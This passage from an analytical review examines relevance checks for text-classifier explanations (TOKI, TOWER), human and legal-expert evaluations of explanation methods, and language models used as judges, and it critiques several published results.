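| HateXplain | 3,002 / 304 | 0.908 | 0.933 | 0.961 | 0.661 | 0.797 | 63% |
| Issues | 2,187 / 45 | 0.980 | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.689 | 0.815 | 28% |
| Direct annotation | 226 / 19 | 0.922 | 0.922 | 0.938 | 0.737 | 0.831 | 50% |

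TOKI is clearly more accurate than passing every prediction, but only on CAMS and the crowd data. The gain is small on HateXplain. On the directly annotated data, TOKI caught 14 ill-founded predictions and raised 14 false alarms, so its accuracy is the same as passing every prediction. TOKI did worse on the Issues data.

Specificity is more useful to someone looking for faults. On the Issues data, TOKI failed about 112 of 2,232 predictions, and 31 of these were ill-founded. A developer could therefore find 31 of the 45 ill-founded predictions by reading 5% of the explanations, which is worthwhile even though most of the alarms are false. Passing every prediction would be more accurate but would find none of them. Specificities of 0.64 to 0.78 mean that TOKI misses 22% to 36% of the ill-founded predictions. Some of these figures are imprecise. The directly annotated data contain only 19 ill-founded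 predictions, so a 95% interval for the specificity runs from about 0.51 to 0.88.

Nguyen Tung and colleagues report in their abstract that TOKI achieves "142% higher accuracy than the naive baseline". The baseline passes a prediction if the classifier's confidence is at least 0.9. Its accuracy was 0.771 on the crowd data, 0.615 on CAMS, 0.640 on HateXplain, 0.944 on Issues and 0.861 on the directly annotated data. TOKI's largest relative gain is on HateXplain, where its accuracy of 0.933 is 46% higher than the baseline's. A gain of 142% is impossible on any of the five datasets, since it would raise even the lowest baseline accuracy to 1.49, above the maximum of 1.

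The baseline is also easy to beat, because on every part of the benchmark it is less accurate than passing every prediction. The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that a classifier's confidence is a poor guide to its reasons. Between 6% and 29% of the predictions with a confidence of at least 0.8 were ill-founded, depending on the data.

A version of TOKI without keywords passed only 1% of the well-founded predictions on HateXplain and Issues, and at most 40% on any part of the benchmark. The keywords that TOKI collects from the classifier's explanations are therefore essential to its results. This also helps to explain why TOWER, which compares each word with the class name, raised so many false alarms.

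Nguyen Tung and colleagues chose TOKI's clustering distance by comparing G-means on the benchmark itself, so the published scores are probably a little too high. With LIME, TOKI took about 140 seconds per prediction on HateXplain, or roughly 600 predictions a day, which seems too slow for the suggested use of monitoring classifiers in real time. With omission, it took 1.5 seconds per prediction, but the G-mean fell from 0.797 to 0.697.

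### What the labels certify

All five kinds of label record whether a list of words looks right to people or leads them to the right answer, but not whether the classifier used those words. A check could therefore reproduce every label and still pass predictions that rest on a shortcut.

The benchmark's own results show how much the labels depend on the explanation method. If π is the share of predictions labelled well-founded, then

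accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity

and the published scores determine π. For TOKI with gradients on HateXplain, the accuracy is 0.684, the sensitivity 0.385 and the specificity 0.785, so π is about 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.87 with omission and 0.91 with LIME. On CAMS the shares are 0.82 with gradients, 0.53 with omission and 0.62 with LIME.

The classifier and the posts were the same each time, so only the lists changed, not the classifier's reasons for its predictions. If a quarter of the predictions are well-founded according to one method and nine tenths according to another, the label describes the explanation rather than the prediction. Nguyen Tung and colleagues acknowledged that unfaithful explanations threaten their results, so they tried three explanation methods. But TOKI's higher scores with LIME show only that its verdicts on LIME's lists match human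 judgements more closely, and a plausible but unfaithful method could produce the same pattern.

People who judge an explanation may not be judging the classifier. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), participants read explanations from a classifier that detects fake reviews. Some took the explanations as accounts of how the system had decided, others took them as a tool for assessing the review, and many combined the two. A high rating can therefore mean that the rater considers the words good evidence in general or finds them a believable account of this prediction. Most participants disliked word highlighting, although a few found it useful for a quick look.

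### Guessing what a classifier will answer

Nguyen's study is useful beyond TOKI's benchmark because it compared human guesses with deletion tests. It tested five kinds of highlighting on a small neural network: LIME with 500 samples, LIME with 5,000 samples, omission, gradients and random words. Five crowd workers guessed the network's answer for each text. On film reviews, they were right 85% to 87% of the time with the three best methods, compared with 52% for random words. On newsgroup posts, the figures were 74% to 79%, compared with 62% for random words.

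The workers saw the whole text as well as the highlights, so they could often guess the answer without the explanation. With ten random words highlighted, 66% of their guesses were right for newsgroup posts the network had classified correctly, but only 51% for posts it had misclassified. TOKI's benchmark uses only correctly classified texts, so some of its "well-founded" labels may mean only that the post was easy to classify.

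Explanations that scored better on deletion tended to produce better guesses. On film reviews, the correlation between the drop in probability after deletion and the share of workers who guessed correctly was between 0.15 and 0.37, and it was higher where the network had made a mistake. The drop, the network's confidence and the type of outcome together explained only 13% of the variation in the workers' success. On correctly classified posts from one of the two newsgroups, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.16).

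One e-mail from the atheism newsgroup suggests a reason. The network confidently assigned it to Christianity, and the highlighted words included "thank", "mail", "seminary" and "question". All of them were more common in the Christianity newsgroup, and deleting a few words changed the prediction, so the explanation did well on the deletion test. But to an outsider most of the words suggest neither topic, and the text was plainly about atheism, so the workers guessed "atheism". In the film reviews, the network had learned to treat "quentin" and "clint" as signs of praise, and most workers who saw these names also guessed wrongly. Human guesses are therefore least reliable for judging explanations that reveal shortcuts, which are what a developer most wants to find.

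Nguyen also replaced some of the highlighted words with random ones to see whether people would notice. Replacing eight of the ten words lowered the share of correct guesses for correctly classified positive reviews from 94% to 74%. This suggests that people respond to the quality of an explanation, but on easy texts they still guess correctly most of the time when the explanation is poor.

### Convincing explanations of poor classifiers

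A good explanation can serve several purposes, and a method that serves one may fail at another. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, tested nine methods on three tasks, using Amazon reviews and abstracts in computer science, mathematics and physics:

1. Choose the more reasonable of two classifiers that predict the same class for a text, with the words or phrases that influenced each one highlighted.
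2. Guess the predicted class from three highlighted fragments, without the rest of the text.
3. Guess the true class of a text that the classifier was unsure about, from fragments for and against the predicted class.

The first task used a well-trained classifier and a deliberately worse one. Their F1 scores were 0.90 and 0.81 on the reviews and 0.94 and 0.85 on the abstracts. A confident right answer earned 1 point and a hesitant one 0.5, while wrong answers lost the same amounts. The table gives average scores for LIME, for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) applied to phrases, and for random words.

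| Task and data | LIME | LRP, phrases | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better classifier, reviews | −0.02 | −0.07 | 0.02 |
| Choose the better classifier, abstracts | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.11 |
| Guess the predicted class, reviews | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Guess the predicted class, abstracts | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Guess the true class, reviews | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Guess the true class, abstracts | −0.02 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

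LIME was the best of the nine methods at showing people which class the classifier had predicted, but it was almost no help in recognising the worse classifier. On the reviews, no method was significantly better than random highlights for this. LIME was also nearly as convincing when the prediction was wrong, scoring 0.64 on misclassified texts in both datasets, compared with 0.74 and 0.75 on correctly classified ones.

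These results matter for relevance checks because TOWER and TOKI do something similar to the second task when they test whether the listed words point to the predicted class. A check that matches human judgement perfectly on this task might still fail to tell a good classifier from a poor one. But the first task was hard. Participants judged one text at a time, both classifiers were fairly accurate, and people tended to prefer whichever explanation had more fragments. The crowd workers who improved the newsgroup classifier each saw ten explanations, and that classifier's fault was much cruder.

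### Legal experts as judges

In specialised fields, crowd workers may not know which words are good reasons. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) asked a legal expert to judge explanations of a classifier that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. The classifier was a version of BERT trained on legal texts, and its F1 score was 0.77. Two methods, MaRC and ISR, extracted passages from the facts of ten cases. The expert saw only those passages and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to establish one.

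ISR's passages failed on both counts in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's failed on both in seven. MaRC still had good deletion scores. On versions of the two standard measures where higher is better, it scored 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for random selection. These scores are less impressive than they seem, because MaRC selects its passages by optimising almost the same two quantities. When Namazov and colleagues masked the selected words and retrained the classifier, neither MaRC nor ISR was the best method.

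The expert's verdicts also don't prove that the classifier had bad reasons. Many of the passages were unreadable fragments, such as "agreement . 7 . on", or left out adjacent words that carried the legal point. Another legal expert, who selected passages for comparison, mostly chose whole paragraphs that kept the order of events. A negative verdict could therefore mean that the classifier relied on legally irrelevant details, that the explanation method cut relevant ones into pieces, or both. A relevance check validated against such verdicts would reject passages with either fault without distinguishing between the two.

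### Language models as judges

Because the experts' time cost thousands of euros, Namazov and colleagues also tested whether language models could replace them. Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemma 2 judged 30 sets of passages, some chosen by the two methods and some by the other expert. The researchers measured agreement with the judging expert using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Llama had the highest kappa on whether the passages were enough to establish a violation, at 0.40 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.71). With examples of the expert's judgements in the prompt, Llama's kappa fell to 0.30, while Gemma's rose from −0.03 to 0.20.

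The models could agree much more with one another than with the expert. When the examples included polished versions of the expert's comments, Mixtral and Gemma agreed with each other at 0.87 but with the expert at only 0.19 and 0.21. Agreement among language models is therefore poor evidence that their judgements are valid. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for written legal reasoning about cases from the same court. Three language models agreed more on how comprehensive the reasoning was than three human annotators did (0.41 compared with 0.09, where 0 is chance), yet each model's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33. Because the annotators agreed so little, their average is a noisy standard, and even an excellent judge could not have correlated with it very strongly.

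Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemma 2 are also well behind current models. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to judge whether written reasons about persuasive images were grounded in the image. Of the 247 reasons the model accepted, a majority of human raters accepted 238, or 96%. The model rejected 33 that people had accepted, so it was somewhat too strict. Each judgement cost about 1.7 cents, compared with an estimated 60 cents for three human raters.

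This is encouraging for screening, but the 96% is a precision, so it depends on how many bad reasons there were to catch, as TOKI's accuracy does. The reasons were also easier to verify, because the judge could compare each one with the image. A judge of highlighted words can compare them with the text but can't tell from it which words the classifier used. A stronger language model's judgements may match people's more closely on plausibility without being a better test of faithfulness.

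### Evidence from behaviour

To validate a check without relying on appearances, researchers have to connect its results with what classifiers do. Nguyen Tung and colleagues partly did this with their word-replacement attacks. On eleven datasets, the success rates of these attacks were 0 to 17.5 percentage points higher than those of attacks that chose synonyms by meaning alone. But the researchers did not compare predictions that passed TOKI with those that failed.

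The Amazon review whose negative label depended on "back" and "through" kept that label under an established set of attacks and when the researchers replaced ten influential words with synonyms. A prediction can therefore depend on a shortcut and still not change under one kind of attack, so a validation study should delete or insert the suspicious words as well as replace them.

Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment, in which crowd workers improved the newsgroup classifier, comes closer to what is missing. It tested human judgement itself, using outside web pages as a measure that did not depend on anyone's opinion of the explanations. Workers removed more words when the explained posts were chosen to cover the most important words, averaging 200 over the three rounds, compared with 157 when the posts were chosen at random.

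The same design would work for TOWER or TOKI. A developer could remove the words that the check flags as unrelated to the class, retrain the classifier and measure its accuracy on labelled texts from another source, then compare the result with that of removing equally influential words at random. If the check identifies shortcuts, accuracy should rise more than in the random comparison. If it mostly flags useful words that are in fact related to the class, accuracy should fall. The labelled texts are needed only to validate the check, which a developer could then use on other classifiers for which no such texts exist.
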